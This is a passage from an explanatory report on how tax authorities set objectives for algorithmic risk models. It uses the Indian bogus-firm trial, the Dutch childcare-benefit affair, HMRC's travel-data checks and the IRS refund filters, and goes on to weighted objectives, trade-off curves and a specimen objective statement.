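A model can also meet its own target without changing what a tax authority achieves. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a field trial of a model for finding bogus firms, which issue fake invoices so that other companies can claim tax credits. The trial followed the Delhi simulation of the model. Officials inspected firms the model had flagged. The researchers randomly withheld some suspicious firms from inspection, which let them measure what the inspections added.

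The model was accurate in simulations and in the field, where inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist. However, the inspections did not significantly increase cancellations of fraudulent registrations or the amount of tax recovered.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose inspectors visit 100 firms flagged by the model, find that 70 don't exist and cancel 45 registrations. The model's hit rate is 70 percent. The tax department doesn't act on the model's flags for another 100 firms, but still cancels 40 of their registrations through its normal work. The first group then has only five more cancellations than the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

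After a close study of how the department worked, Barwahwala and colleagues give selection bias as one reason for the disappointing result. A model trained only on firms that the department has already caught may become very good at finding firms that the department would have caught anyway. The International Growth Centre also points to a mismatch between the labels and the law, because the models were trained on proxies that did not correspond exactly to violations officials could act on.

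The other reason is that the model was hard to fit into existing administrative systems. A prediction recovers no money until someone inspects the firm, prepares a legally sound case, cancels the registration and pursues whoever used the invoices. Mittra, Siwale and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, report that the teams lacked the resources to act effectively on the model's predictions. A related problem in Senegal was that inspectors were less likely to carry out the audits selected using the risk score.

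The increase was not statistically significant, but the trial may have missed a modest benefit. The trial's result is still much better evidence of the model's value to the tax department than the model's accuracy on past cases, which would have been just as high if nobody had ever used it.

Hit rates from real inspections have similar limits. The International Growth Centre's *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?* reports that tools for finding bogus firms in India raised auditors' hit rate by 15 percentage points. This means auditors got better at choosing whom to inspect, but it doesn't show how much tax they recovered. In Paraguay, preliminary results suggest that a customs algorithm raised the share of inspections that found fraud from 18 to 73 percent while cutting full inspections by about 70 percent. At those rates, 100 inspections would have found 18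 frauds before, and the 30 that replaced them would find about 22. The number of frauds found therefore rose by only about a fifth, although the hit rate quadrupled. The larger benefit went to importers, most of whom no longer had to wait for an inspection.

### The case for targets

An authority without targets can be hard to hold to account. Cohn, in *IRS tax revenue reached record high but enforcement fell*, reports from a TIGTA review that US taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, while revenue from audits fell by 35 percent. The total alone would not have shown that decline. HMRC published its six headline targets for 2025–26 in advance, so British readers know that it missed five of them.

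Removing pressure for results can also lead staff to do less. IRS property seizures fell from about 10,000 in fiscal 1997 to 161 in fiscal 1999. Section 1204 was not the only cause, since the same law gave taxpayers new rights and made some kinds of misconduct grounds for dismissal. Some of the earlier seizures may have been unjustified, but the number fell so far that the IRS must also have stopped making many lawful and useful ones. In Punjab, where collectors had little reward for collecting more, even a crude revenue target raised money, and apart from the bribes, service did not obviously get worse for most taxpayers.

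The risks depend partly on who has to meet the target. An auditor with a revenue quota can meet it by pressing a taxpayer for money that may not be due. A national office with a revenue target has more legitimate ways to meet it, such as better data or more staff, though it can also pass the pressure down to auditors, as the IRS did before 1998.

The design of the Indian trial offers a target that is harder to meet by choosing easy cases. An authority could withhold a random sample of flagged returns from audit and judge its system by how much more tax it eventually collects from the audited group than from the unaudited one. Closing cases quickly would improve the result only if it brought in more tax, and flagging people who would have paid anyway would not improve it. The authority would have to leave some probable evasion alone for a while, and managers who need results this quarter would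 have to wait.

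## The cost to taxpayers who have done nothing wrong

The additional tax a system brings in does not measure the harm to people it flags by mistake. When an authority freezes an honest family's refund, the family may pay its rent late, spend days collecting documents and hire an adviser. If the authority releases the money three months later, its revenue figures look the same as if it had never made the mistake.

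A false positive is a flag on a return or claim that is correct. The no-change rate includes some of these cases, but a letter that takes ten minutes to answer counts the same as an audit that lasts a year.

Leaving the cost to innocent taxpayers out of the algorithm's objective matters most when the authority can stop a payment before investigating. Freezing a refund costs the authority far less than an audit, so it can make many more mistakes on the same budget.

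### When a flag is worth acting on

Suppose a flagged claim has a probability p of being wrong. Stopping a wrong claim saves B, and stopping a correct one does harm worth C. The expected gain from a stop is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is above zero only when

p > C / (B + C)

If stopping a wrong claim saves $1,000 (B) and acting against a correct one does $4,000 of harm (C), acting is worthwhile only when the chance that a claim is wrong is above 4,000 / 5,000, or 80 percent. An authority that acts on 100 flagged claims, each with a 60 percent chance of being wrong, can expect to save $60,000 on 60 wrong claims and do $160,000 of harm to the other 40 people. Its accounts show a gain of $60,000, although the overall result is a loss of $100,000.

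| Harm from a wrong stop (C), with B at $1,000 | Probability of error needed to justify a stop |
|---|---|
| $0 | Above 0% |
| $100 | Above 9% |
| $1,000 | Above 50% |
| $4,000 | Above 80% |

If C is zero, a flag with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth acting on. Including the cost of handling each case, K, raises the threshold to (C + K) / (B + C), but if K is $20 and C is still zero, the threshold is only 2 percent. An objective based on revenue or detections implicitly sets C at zero.

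B is what the authority saves compared with its next best option. If it could write to the claimant first and stop the payment a month later, stopping it immediately saves only one month's money.

C varies from person to person. The *Annual Report to Congress* by the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, warns that late refunds may leave people on lower incomes unable to meet basic living expenses. The authority can reduce C by keeping its forms short and answering its phones. Lost trust is harder to price, and it could also reduce revenue if people become less willing to report honestly.

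Some people would reject the calculation, because it allows a large enough saving to justify any harm to an innocent family. They could use a constraint instead, such as a rule that nobody loses a payment before having a chance to reply.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 its benefits office used a risk-classification model to choose which applications staff should check. Analysts trained the model on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, so it predicted how likely an application was to contain an error. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored so high.

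One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the benefits office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities after it no longer needed them, and had used nationality in searches for organized fraud. In 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

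The Dutch government measured the success of its anti-fraud work by the money recovered. After a 2013 scandal over benefits paid to Bulgarians who did not live in the Netherlands, it funded more of this work on the understanding that the money recovered would cover the cost. Amnesty International argued that this gave the tax authority a reason to reclaim as much as it could, whether or not its accusations were right.

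This can be worse than setting C at zero. If the authority counts money taken from honest parents as recovered fraud, a mistake improves its results. Suppose every stop brings in €1,000, whether or not the claim was wrong. The measured gain is then

p × €1,000 + (1 − p) × €1,000 = €1,000

for any value of p, so a more accurate model looks no better than a random one.

Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because a document was missing or they had not paid a small part of their own contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The office refused ordinary payment plans to parents it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The model was only one way parents came to lose benefits. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and stopped benefits for many of an agency's clients at once, including parents against whom it had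 no individual evidence.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the next month. A fuller parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), concluded in 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed and that the same could happen again.

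The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim. Almost 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 it had recognized roughly 40,000 of them, although many were still waiting for a decision on further losses. The minimum payments come to about €1.2 billion. If €30,000 fairly compensates for a wrong stop and a correct one saved €10,000, the office should have acted only when it was more than 75 percent likely to be right.

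### HMRC and the travel records

HMRC collects tax and also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2025 it used Home Office travel records to look for claimants who had moved abroad without reporting the move. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

The matching searched for claimants who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. It used airline records, which showed who had planned to travel, including people who never boarded. The records left out ferries and trains, so someone who flew out and came back by sea still appeared to be abroad. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish residence.

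In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed people who still had a job in the UK. HMRC stopped payments to the other 3,656 claimants and found 61 percent of them ineligible. For the full rollout, from August 2025, experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The records also covered five years instead of 12 months, a change HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

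| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, the payroll check came before HMRC stopped any money. In the rollout it came afterwards, so 14,156 families, or 59 percent, lost payments before HMRC cleared them. (The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a figure of over 8,000, which appears to leave out the payroll group.)

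These outcomes could be wrong in either direction. HMRC let people in the rollout confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the UK. It also stopped paying people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. About 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

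The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. The letter about the trip arrived two years later. Most of the families probably received HMRC's longer, 73-question form. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of the UK and return by road through Ireland.

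HMRC counted suspected frauds, the share it confirmed, and the losses it prevented. It did not directly measure what happened to claimants, and could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore a payment. It had forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years, and a return of £14 for every £1 it spent. That ratio excludes any harm to families. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or 23 pence for each of the 14,156 families.

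HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £4,200 for every family whose benefit it wrongly stopped. If the average harm to those families was less than that, the rollout did more good than doing nothing. But HMRC could have asked families about their eligibility before stopping payments. Compared with asking first, an immediate stop saved roughly a month's benefit for each ineligible claimant, or about £117 for a claimant with one child at 2026–27 rates. At the pilot's ineligibility rate of 61 percent, stopping first was worthwhile only if it did less than about £183 of harm to an eligible family. At the rollout's lower rate, the limit was about £75.

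According to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the removal of the checks a "costly error". The head of HMRC apologized. HMRC opened no more cases under the original process after October 2025. In March 2026 it restarted with 50 cases a week, using a payroll check at the beginning and records of ferry and rail journeys. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments.

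### The IRS's refund filters

The IRS holds refunds that its software flags as possibly fraudulent. One set of filters, 76 in 2025, screens for identity theft, in which a criminal files a return in someone else's name to collect a refund. The IRS holds the refund until it confirms from its own records that the return is genuine or the taxpayer proves their identity. Other filters screen for invented income or tax withholding.

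In the latest counts from the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), the identity-theft filters selected about 2.6 million returns between January 1 and April 18, 2026. The IRS released refunds on about 1.2 million of these returns, 887,000 of them after the taxpayer had proved their identity. By the same date it had confirmed 59,000 cases of identity theft.

At least 44 percent of the selected returns therefore appear to have been genuine. The final share will probably be higher, because more than half of the cases were still unresolved. The false-detection rate is the share of selected returns that turn out to be legitimate. The latest full rate was 52 percent, for returns processed in 2024, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026). The rate was 55 percent in 2023 and averaged 59 percent from 2018 to 2022. Some filters for other kinds of refund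 fraud had rates above 80 percent in 2018, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019).

TIGTA also notes that the 2.4 million legitimate returns selected in 2024 were only 1.4 percent of all returns filed. That is roughly an average filer's chance of being held up by mistake. To set the threshold, the IRS needs the 52 percent figure, which shows how far it can trust a flag.

The IRS protected $4.2 billion in 2024, or about $1,750 for each legitimate return it held. By the formula, the filters did more good than harm if the people who filed those returns lost less than that on average. The loss is probably much smaller for someone who proves their identity online and has the return processed about two weeks later. Others have to phone the identity-verification line, which received 2.4 million calls in the 2026 filing season. Staff answered 19 percent of them.

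An average can also hide a filter that isn't worth having. In 2024 the IRS widened some filters to catch a growing type of fraud, which TIGTA does not name publicly. Selections of these returns rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22 to 50 percent. The change therefore caught about 185,000 more returns, of which roughly 114,000, or 62 percent, were legitimate. The decision whether to keep the wider filters should rest on the 62 percent, because the old filters would have caught the other returns anyway.

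The false-detection rate probably misses honest people who never answer the letter. This can make the selection look more accurate than it is, as can unanswered audit letters about the EITC. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Potentially Legitimate Taxpayers Not Receiving Their Refunds* (2024) studied people whose refunds for 2020 were still frozen about three years later. A follow-up letter led more of them to contact the IRS, but the IRS did not adopt a recommendation based on this result.

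By mid-April 2026, the filters for other refund fraud had selected 218,000 returns, and the IRS had cleared 28 percent of them, compared with 42 percent a year earlier. The drop could mean that the filters had improved or that the IRS was taking longer to clear honest people, and the counts alone don't show which.

### Which failures belong to the objective

Better software would have prevented only some of this, although critics often blame "the algorithm" for all of it. A useful test is to imagine correcting only one of the faults.

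Even if the Dutch model had ignored nationality and picked only applications with real errors, a parent could still have lost a year's benefit over a small error. The fault lay in the law, or in how officials read it, and the highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until 2019, so parents who challenged a decision had little chance of winning. If the courts had required proportionate repayments from the start, the debts would have been far smaller, but the model would still have singled out foreigners.

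The main failure of Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that used tax data, was that it unlawfully calculated debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year.

In the HMRC case, the travel data were flawed, and adding ferries and trains will correct part of the problem. The 73 questions made it harder for eligible families to appeal and put a mistake right. HMRC removed the payroll check so easily because of the objective it was working to. Staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal assessment of the risk to claimants. Dropping the check solved a staffing problem, and none of HMRC's measures directly counted the harm. One of them, the share of cases confirmed as fraudulent, would eventually have fallen, but only after thousands of families had lost their payments.

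The IRS has paid more attention to its mistakes. It tracks its false-detection rate and adjusts its filters to reduce it. Some of its errors come from legal deadlines that delay the data it needs. Pension providers have until March 31 to report what they paid, so when returns reporting pension income arrived in 2024, the IRS lacked these records for 75 percent of them. Unanswered phone calls make it harder for taxpayers to challenge a mistake, and this would hurt honest people whichever filters the IRS chose.

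### The authorities' defense

Undetected fraud also harms innocent taxpayers. If a thief's return gets past the filters, the person named on it can wait far longer than someone the IRS flags by mistake. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, more than 500,000 victims of identity theft were waiting an average of about 20 months in 2026. The IRS argues that proving one's identity is a smaller burden than this. That is a good reason to count the victim's harm as part of B, which lowers the threshold for holding a refund.

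The filters protected $7 billion in 2024 and most of 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) reports that fraud and error cost the British public between £55 billion and £81 billion a year, and that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticized the government for using data too little to stop it. Child benefit is especially exposed because HMRC may not contact a family between the child's birth and 16th birthday, so a wrong payment can continue for years.

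HMRC pointed out that the alternative was to ask every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, while its own checks would affect less than 1 percent of recipients. That comparison is fair when a check is a letter with a few questions, but much weaker when it means a sudden loss of income, because HMRC could ask all 6.9 million families to reconfirm without first stopping anyone's payments.

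Large total losses justify looking for fraud, but they do not make any particular flag more likely to be right. An authority does not always have to choose between catching fraud and sparing honest people. HMRC's payroll check screened out families who had good evidence of living in the UK, and would have let few ineligible claimants through. In the 2026 filing season the IRS released 269,000 refunds from its identity-theft filters without asking the taxpayer for anything, up from 24,000 a year earlier. It also confirmed 59,000 thefts, down from 68,000, but the published counts do not show whether thieves filed fewer returns or got more of those returns through.

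## Writing an objective that holds several goals

HMRC staff could drop the payroll check at a workshop because none of HMRC's measures counted the families that the check protected. A written objective makes such a change harder, since whoever removes a safeguard has to amend the document that requires it. Turning a legal mandate into an objective takes six steps:

1. State the goal in words.
2. List what the authority values and whom the system could harm.
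3. Pick a target variable and record how it differs from the goal.
4. Decide what to maximize and what to treat as a constraint.
5. Set the thresholds.
6. Name the people who may change any of this.

### The goal in words

The Dutch tax administration's enforcement strategy aims at compliance, meaning that people follow the tax rules without being forced to. But its risk models came from a 2015 investment plan to cut the tax gap by €750 million a year. *Datagedreven selectie van aangiften door de Belastingdienst* (2019), a report by the national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), found that analysts had trained the income-tax models only on corrections that brought in money.

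The two aims differ, because somebody who pays €500 too much has failed to comply without adding to the tax gap. The models brought such people to an auditor's attention only by accident. The mistake could cost them more than the €500, because the Dutch government also uses recorded income to set benefits and student grants. The audit office recommended models that detect errors in both directions, and the junior finance minister replied that work on one such model had begun.

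Similarly, GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS had no process for ensuring that its AI investments contribute to agency-wide goals.

A goal should describe an outcome. The European Commission's *Building Towards Outcome Measurement in Tax Administration* (2020) distinguishes outcomes, the aims an authority achieves through its own actions, from inputs (the resources it spends) and outputs (the work it does). If refund claims become more accurate because businesses bought better accounting software, the authority can't count the improvement as its own outcome.

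The additional tax from audits is an output. A scoping paper for the OECD's *Measures of Tax Compliance Outcomes* (2013) points out that successful prevention can reduce this figure. Suppose 1,000 random audits find errors averaging €2,000 on 30 percent of returns, or €600,000. The authority then improves its form, and the error rate falls to 10 percent. The same number of audits now finds only €200,000, although taxpayers are paying more of what they owe.

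Some systems would look worthless if judged only by audit results, because when they succeed there is nothing for an auditor to correct. For example, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Turnover tax Absenteeism Prevention and Attendance (OMV)* describes a model that predicts which businesses will miss the deadline for a value added tax (VAT) return, so that staff can phone them beforehand.

The OECD's finished guide (2014) suggests two alternatives to audit yield, according to Regfollower. One is the total effect on revenue, and the other is "tax assured", roughly the share of the tax base that the authority can show to be correct. Neither can rank individual returns, so the ranking still has to use a proxy. The outcome belongs in the stated goal and in a yearly test of the system. That test needs a baseline measured before the launch, and the European Commission's guide warns that researchers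 often arrive too late to measure one.

### What to predict, and what the prediction leaves out

A business pays VAT on its purchases and charges it on its sales, and if it has paid more than it charged, it can claim the difference back. A tax authority that audits these refunds values correct refunds and knowledge of how common errors are. The authority could harm honest businesses that need the cash, and businesses that claim too little and never find out. It could also harm people outside the program. In the Netherlands, the audit office noted that more refund audits meant less staff time for other work, such as helping new businesses with their returns.

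Turning a list like this into a target variable takes more judgment than it seems to. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project at an American company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. One of the two researchers worked with the parent company's data scientists for six months. Managers wanted to supply "better" leads. The team first took this to mean people a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions. It then tried to predict credit scores, which it had for about 10 percent of the leads, and finally whether a score was above 500. The best model did slightly better than chance on the difficult cases near 500, and the company halted the project.

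Each change made sense given the data, but each also changed who would benefit. A cutoff of 500 would have excluded someone with a score of 450. A model that matched people to dealers could have found that person a lender, but it would also have repeated any bias in the dealers' past decisions. The team did not debate these consequences. The cost and availability of data shaped the target far more than anyone's values did. This is one company in a different business, so it is only indirect evidence about tax offices, but tax analysts also have to work with whatever past audits recorded.

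A written record of each substitution makes the choice easier to question later. For VAT refunds it might read:

- The goal is correct refunds, but the model predicts corrections, so it ignores errors that auditors miss.
- The corrections come from desk audits, so convincing fake invoices count as genuine.
- The records treat a business that never replied as one that made a false claim.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) adds two choices to the same record: which inputs the model may use and which cases it will score. It also recommends testing whether the target predicts related outcomes. If businesses with large predicted corrections are no more likely than others to have later claims refused, the target may be measuring something else.

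### One formula for several goals

Once the authority has a target, it can combine its goals by choosing the audits that maximize the total of

T + D − C − w × H

For each return, T is the expected tax, D is the expected deterrence, C is the cost of the audit and H is the expected harm to compliant taxpayers. H equals the probability that the return is correct multiplied by the harm an audit would do in that case. The weight w sets how much H counts, so the authority ignores the harm if w is 0 and treats €1 of harm as equal to €1 of revenue if w is 1. A weight above 1 is defensible because recovered tax moves from a taxpayer to the treasury, while the time an honest business spends on paperwork is lost to everyone.

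The choice is subject to three constraints:

- The audits cost no more than the budget.
- The authority draws at least a set share of them by chance.
- The audit rates of named groups differ by no more than a set limit.

The four refund claims below are invented. Deterrence is the same for each because all four would get the same kind of audit and because estimates for individuals are too noisy to use.

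| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Error if wrong | T | D | C | Harm if correct | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | 20% | €20,000 | €4,000 | €400 | €600 | €2,500 | €2,000 |
| Builder | 50% | €6,000 | €3,000 | €400 | €500 | €1,000 | €500 |
| Web shop | 30% | €8,000 | €2,400 | €400 | €300 | €1,500 | €1,050 |
| Café | 75% | €2,000 | €1,500 | €400 | €100 | €400 | €100 |

The ranking changes as the weight on harm rises:

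| Claim | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | €3,800 (1st) | €1,800 (2nd) | −€200 (4th) |
| Builder | €2,900 (2nd) | €2,400 (1st) | €1,900 (1st) |
| Web shop | €2,500 (3rd) | €1,450 (4th) | €400 (3rd) |
| Café | €1,800 (4th) | €1,700 (3rd) | €1,600 (2nd) |

The exporter is probably honest, and a delay to its large refund could leave it short of cash. If the authority has staff for two audits, it picks the exporter and the builder while the weight is below about 1.05, and the café and the builder above that. At a weight of 2, the exporter isn't worth auditing even if staff are idle.

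The estimate of harm matters as much as the weight. If an audit would do the exporter half as much harm as estimated, the exporter ranks above the café until the weight reaches about 2.2. An authority could therefore learn more by asking a few hundred businesses how much harm their last audit did than by debating the weight at length.

The authority could also pay the exporter first and audit afterwards. If this reduced the harm from €2,500 to €500, the exporter's score at a weight of 2 would rise from −€200 to €3,000, the highest of the four, provided that the authority could still get the money back.

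The selection also depends on whether the budget limits spending or the number of audits. If the authority had €600 to spend instead of staff for two audits, it would pick the builder and the café at all three weights, because auditing both costs as much as auditing the exporter alone.

The authority sets aside budget for random audits first, unless it uses a method such as Adaptive Bin Sampling that builds chance into the ranking. The limit on group differences has to apply to the final list, because Black and colleagues found that fairness rules imposed during training could fail among the few returns selected. Officials should also check that no effect is counted twice, a risk the OECD paper raises for measures of this kind. For example, if D already includes the tax lost when an audit discourages honest reporting, H should exclude it.

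### Trade-off curves and the price of a limit

A trade-off curve shows the best available result on one goal at each level of another. There are six ways to choose two of the four claims. Two of these are worse than some other pair on both harm and revenue, which leaves four points on the curve:

| Pair | Expected harm | Expected net revenue (T + D − C) |
|---|---|---|
| Builder and café | €600 | €4,700 |
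| Builder and web shop | €1,550 | €5,400 |
| Exporter and café | €2,100 | €5,600 |
| Exporter and builder | €2,500 | €6,700 |

Suppose the authority leaves w out of its formula and caps expected harm at €600. It then has to choose the builder and the café, giving up €2,000 of net revenue to avoid €1,900 of harm. The cap therefore costs about €1.05 of net revenue per euro of harm avoided, which economists call its shadow price. This is also the weight at which the café replaced the exporter. Officials who regard protection from harm as a right may refuse to loosen the cap however much revenue it loses, but they should still know the amount.

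A limit on the number of audits also has a price, which is the revenue the next audit would have brought in. The Dutch audit office reconstructed the revenue curve for a file of 51,459 refund claims, ranked by the tax administration's model. Auditing the top 13,000 would bring in €20 million, or about €1,540 each. The next 13,000 would add €10 million, or about €770 each, and the remaining 25,459 just under €10 million, or less than €400 each. An authority that stops at 26,000 therefore forgoes a next audit worth somewhere between €400 and €770. That makes sense if the audit would cost at least as much in staff time, weighted harm and other work left undone.

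The Algemene Rekenkamer found no analysis in the Dutch administration that weighed the cost of additional audits against the revenue from them. Managers fixed the number of audits first, and that number determined the risk threshold. At the end of 2016, too many suspicious income-tax returns were waiting, so managers cut the number from 816,000 to 350,000, mainly to fit the available staff.

The audit office wanted the administration to reverse the order by first deciding what risk was acceptable and then working out how many staff it needed. This would show parliament what it was getting for its money. But the office's own figures suggest that an acceptable risk is hard to find in the data. For income tax, auditing the 1,600 riskiest returns would bring in €500,000, and it would take 3,700 to bring in €1 million. The yield per audit falls so gradually that there is no obvious place to stop,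 so the administration has to use judgment to set the threshold whether it starts from risk or from staff numbers.

### When each way of combining goals misleads

A weighted sum can hide its real weights. If analysts add a risk score that runs from 0 to 100 to a burden score that runs from 0 to 10 and call the weights equal, risk will usually dominate. Converting everything to money avoids this, as the formula does, but a weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. No value of w selects the builder and the web shop, although a cap of €1,600 on harm does. (With thousands of claims to choose from, such gaps mostly disappear.)

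Constraints don't have that problem, but they give the authority no reason to do better than the limit, and their wording matters a great deal. When the Dutch administration replaced its old selection rules for VAT refunds with a risk model, the hit rate doubled from 17 to 34 percent, but the administration also increased its audits from 32,000 to 40,000 a year. It therefore audited almost as many correct claims as before, about 26,400 a year compared with 26,600. The change would have looked like a great improvement under a minimum hit rate, but almost no improvement under a cap on the number of correct claims audited.

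In a priority order, the authority satisfies the most important goal first and uses the next one only to break ties. Predicted amounts of tax almost never tie exactly, so the second goal may have no effect. For example, an authority that put revenue first would choose the random forest in Black and colleagues' experiment over gradient boosting, even though the forest raised only slightly more revenue and had a higher no-change rate. The authority can give the second goal more influence by sorting returns into bands. If it treats all claims with expected tax of €3,000 to €5,000 as equal, it ranks the exporter and the builder by harm, which puts the builder first.

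People may still find it easier to agree on how to rank goals than on a set of weights. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), teams of stakeholders negotiated which measures of fairness an AI system should meet. Two teams put equal treatment of comparable subgroups first and kept a test of fairness to individuals as a backup. This test checks whether a decision would change if the person belonged to a different group. An authority that adopted such a ranking would also have to write down when the backup takes over.

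Separate budgets suit programs whose goals are hard to compare, such as phone calls before a deadline and audits after it. They keep the calls funded when a single ranking would give them no credit. But last year's split can become permanent. If the last €1,000 spent on audits protects €3,000 and the last €1,000 spent on calls protects €8,000, moving money to the calls would help, but neither manager has a reason to suggest it. Comparing the programs' marginal returns once a year would reveal this, even with rough estimates.

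### Who should set the weights

The weight on harm determines how much inconvenience honest people must accept so that the state can collect more tax. That is a political question, and the strongest argument for letting legislators decide it is that voters can remove them. For this reason, the Dutch audit office wanted the trade-off between risk and staff to be clear to parliament. The junior minister replied that the administration's annual plan already covered this. The office disagreed, because the plan mostly shows how the administration divides its existing staff among tasks.

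But politicians can choose badly, as the Dutch government did when it expected anti-fraud work to pay for itself. Legislators also act slowly and rarely see how a number in a statute would change a ranking. A published weight could also help dishonest taxpayers work out which claims are unlikely to be checked.

Managers know their programs and can adjust a weight within weeks. But they also answer for the results, so a manager who is short of staff or behind on a revenue target has an incentive to lower the weight on harm.

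Analysts understand best what the data can support, and many choices come up mid-project, when there may be no time to consult anyone. One possible input to the Dutch income-tax model was whether the taxpayer had a recently issued citizen service number. Among people filing returns, this would mostly identify migrants. The data department replaced it with whether this was the person's first return. The audit office thought it unclear whether the change removed the risk of profiling. It noted that a project leader and a privacy officer were making such decisions, and wanted the department's management team to make them.

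Dividing the work seems better than giving it all to one group. Analysts can draw the trade-off curve, managers can choose a point on it and formally take responsibility for it, and legislators can set limits on the managers' choice. Each group then decides matters it understands or is accountable for. This still depends on analysts showing managers the whole curve, not just the point the analysts prefer.

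The OECD's *Compliance management* (2025) describes a method under which Spain's tax agency can proceed with an AI project only if every party involved, including the legal and security staff, accepts that the project meets their standards. This gives several departments a veto, which can stop an unlawful model but doesn't determine which of two lawful weights to use.

International guidance is also more useful for approving a system than for choosing its weights. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration* (Aslett, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), a technical note from the International Monetary Fund, provides a sample AI policy and a method for assessing the risk of each use. The OECD has set up a project group to turn its general principles on AI into practical tools for tax administrations.

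Someone has to record the decision, whoever makes it. IRS policy requires the official responsible for AI to set up processes for documenting, tracking and evaluating each use, with independent reviews of those that could affect people most. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), federal rules require a written assessment that covers the purpose of each high-impact system, but two of the five case-selection systems that TIGTA examined had no such assessment. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026.

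### A specimen objective statement

The Dutch tax administration's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Signal model office test OB (OBN)*, briefly describes the model it uses for VAT refunds. The entry says that the administration receives about 2.6 million refund claims a year and does not want to burden businesses unnecessarily. But the score it describes combines only the chance of an error and its possible size, so the ranking does not account for the burden on businesses.

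The entry does list the model's legal basis, which officials may have to defend. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) named this model in a letter to parliament when discussing whether the administration's risk models comply with data-protection law.

The statement below is for an invented authority that receives 200,000 refund claims a year from small businesses and has staff for 5,000 audits.

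| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The VAT act requires the authority to pay correct refunds promptly and to refuse incorrect ones. |
| Goal | Every small business receives the refund it is due, no more and no less, with as little delay and paperwork as possible. |
| Valued | Correct refunds, later compliance, and reliable knowledge of how common errors are. |
| Possible harm | Honest businesses wait for cash or spend time on documents. Businesses that claim too little lose money. |
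| Target variable | The amount by which an audit would reduce the refund. |
| Known differences from the goal | Auditors miss some fake invoices. The target gives no credit for finding claims that are too low. Training data exclude businesses that did not reply, so the model may misjudge similar ones. |
| Maximize | Expected tax + expected deterrence − audit cost − 1.5 × expected harm to compliant businesses. A yearly survey supplies the harm estimate. |
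| Constraints | At most 5,000 audits, including at least 250 drawn by chance and 250 of claims that look too low. Among claims of similar size, the audit rate for businesses under two years old is at most twice the rate for older ones. |
| Thresholds | No ranked audit goes ahead with a score below zero. The authority holds a refund before hearing from the business only if the chance of an error is above 80 percent, because a wrongful hold does about €2,000 of harm and a justified one saves €500. |
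| Human decision | An auditor reads every selected claim, may drop it with a written reason, and alone decides on any correction. |
| Outcome test | The random audits estimate the share of correct claims. If about 80 percent are correct, the estimate is accurate to within roughly 5 percentage points. The authority also leaves 200 high-scoring claims unaudited, chosen by lot, and compares those businesses' later claims with those of audited ones. |
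| Who may change it | Parliament sets the limit on group differences. The authority's board sets the weight, the thresholds and the number of audits. Analysts may retrain the model on the same target but may not change the target. |
| Changes to safeguards | Anyone who proposes removing a safeguard must first estimate in writing how many honest businesses this would affect. The board decides. |
| Expiry | The statement lapses after 12 months unless the board signs it again. |

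## How tax professionals can review an objective in use

A board that renews an objective statement every 12 months needs evidence that the objective still serves the goal. A reviewer has to find out whom the system selects, what happens to them and whom it overlooks, because the model's accuracy isn't evidence of this.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
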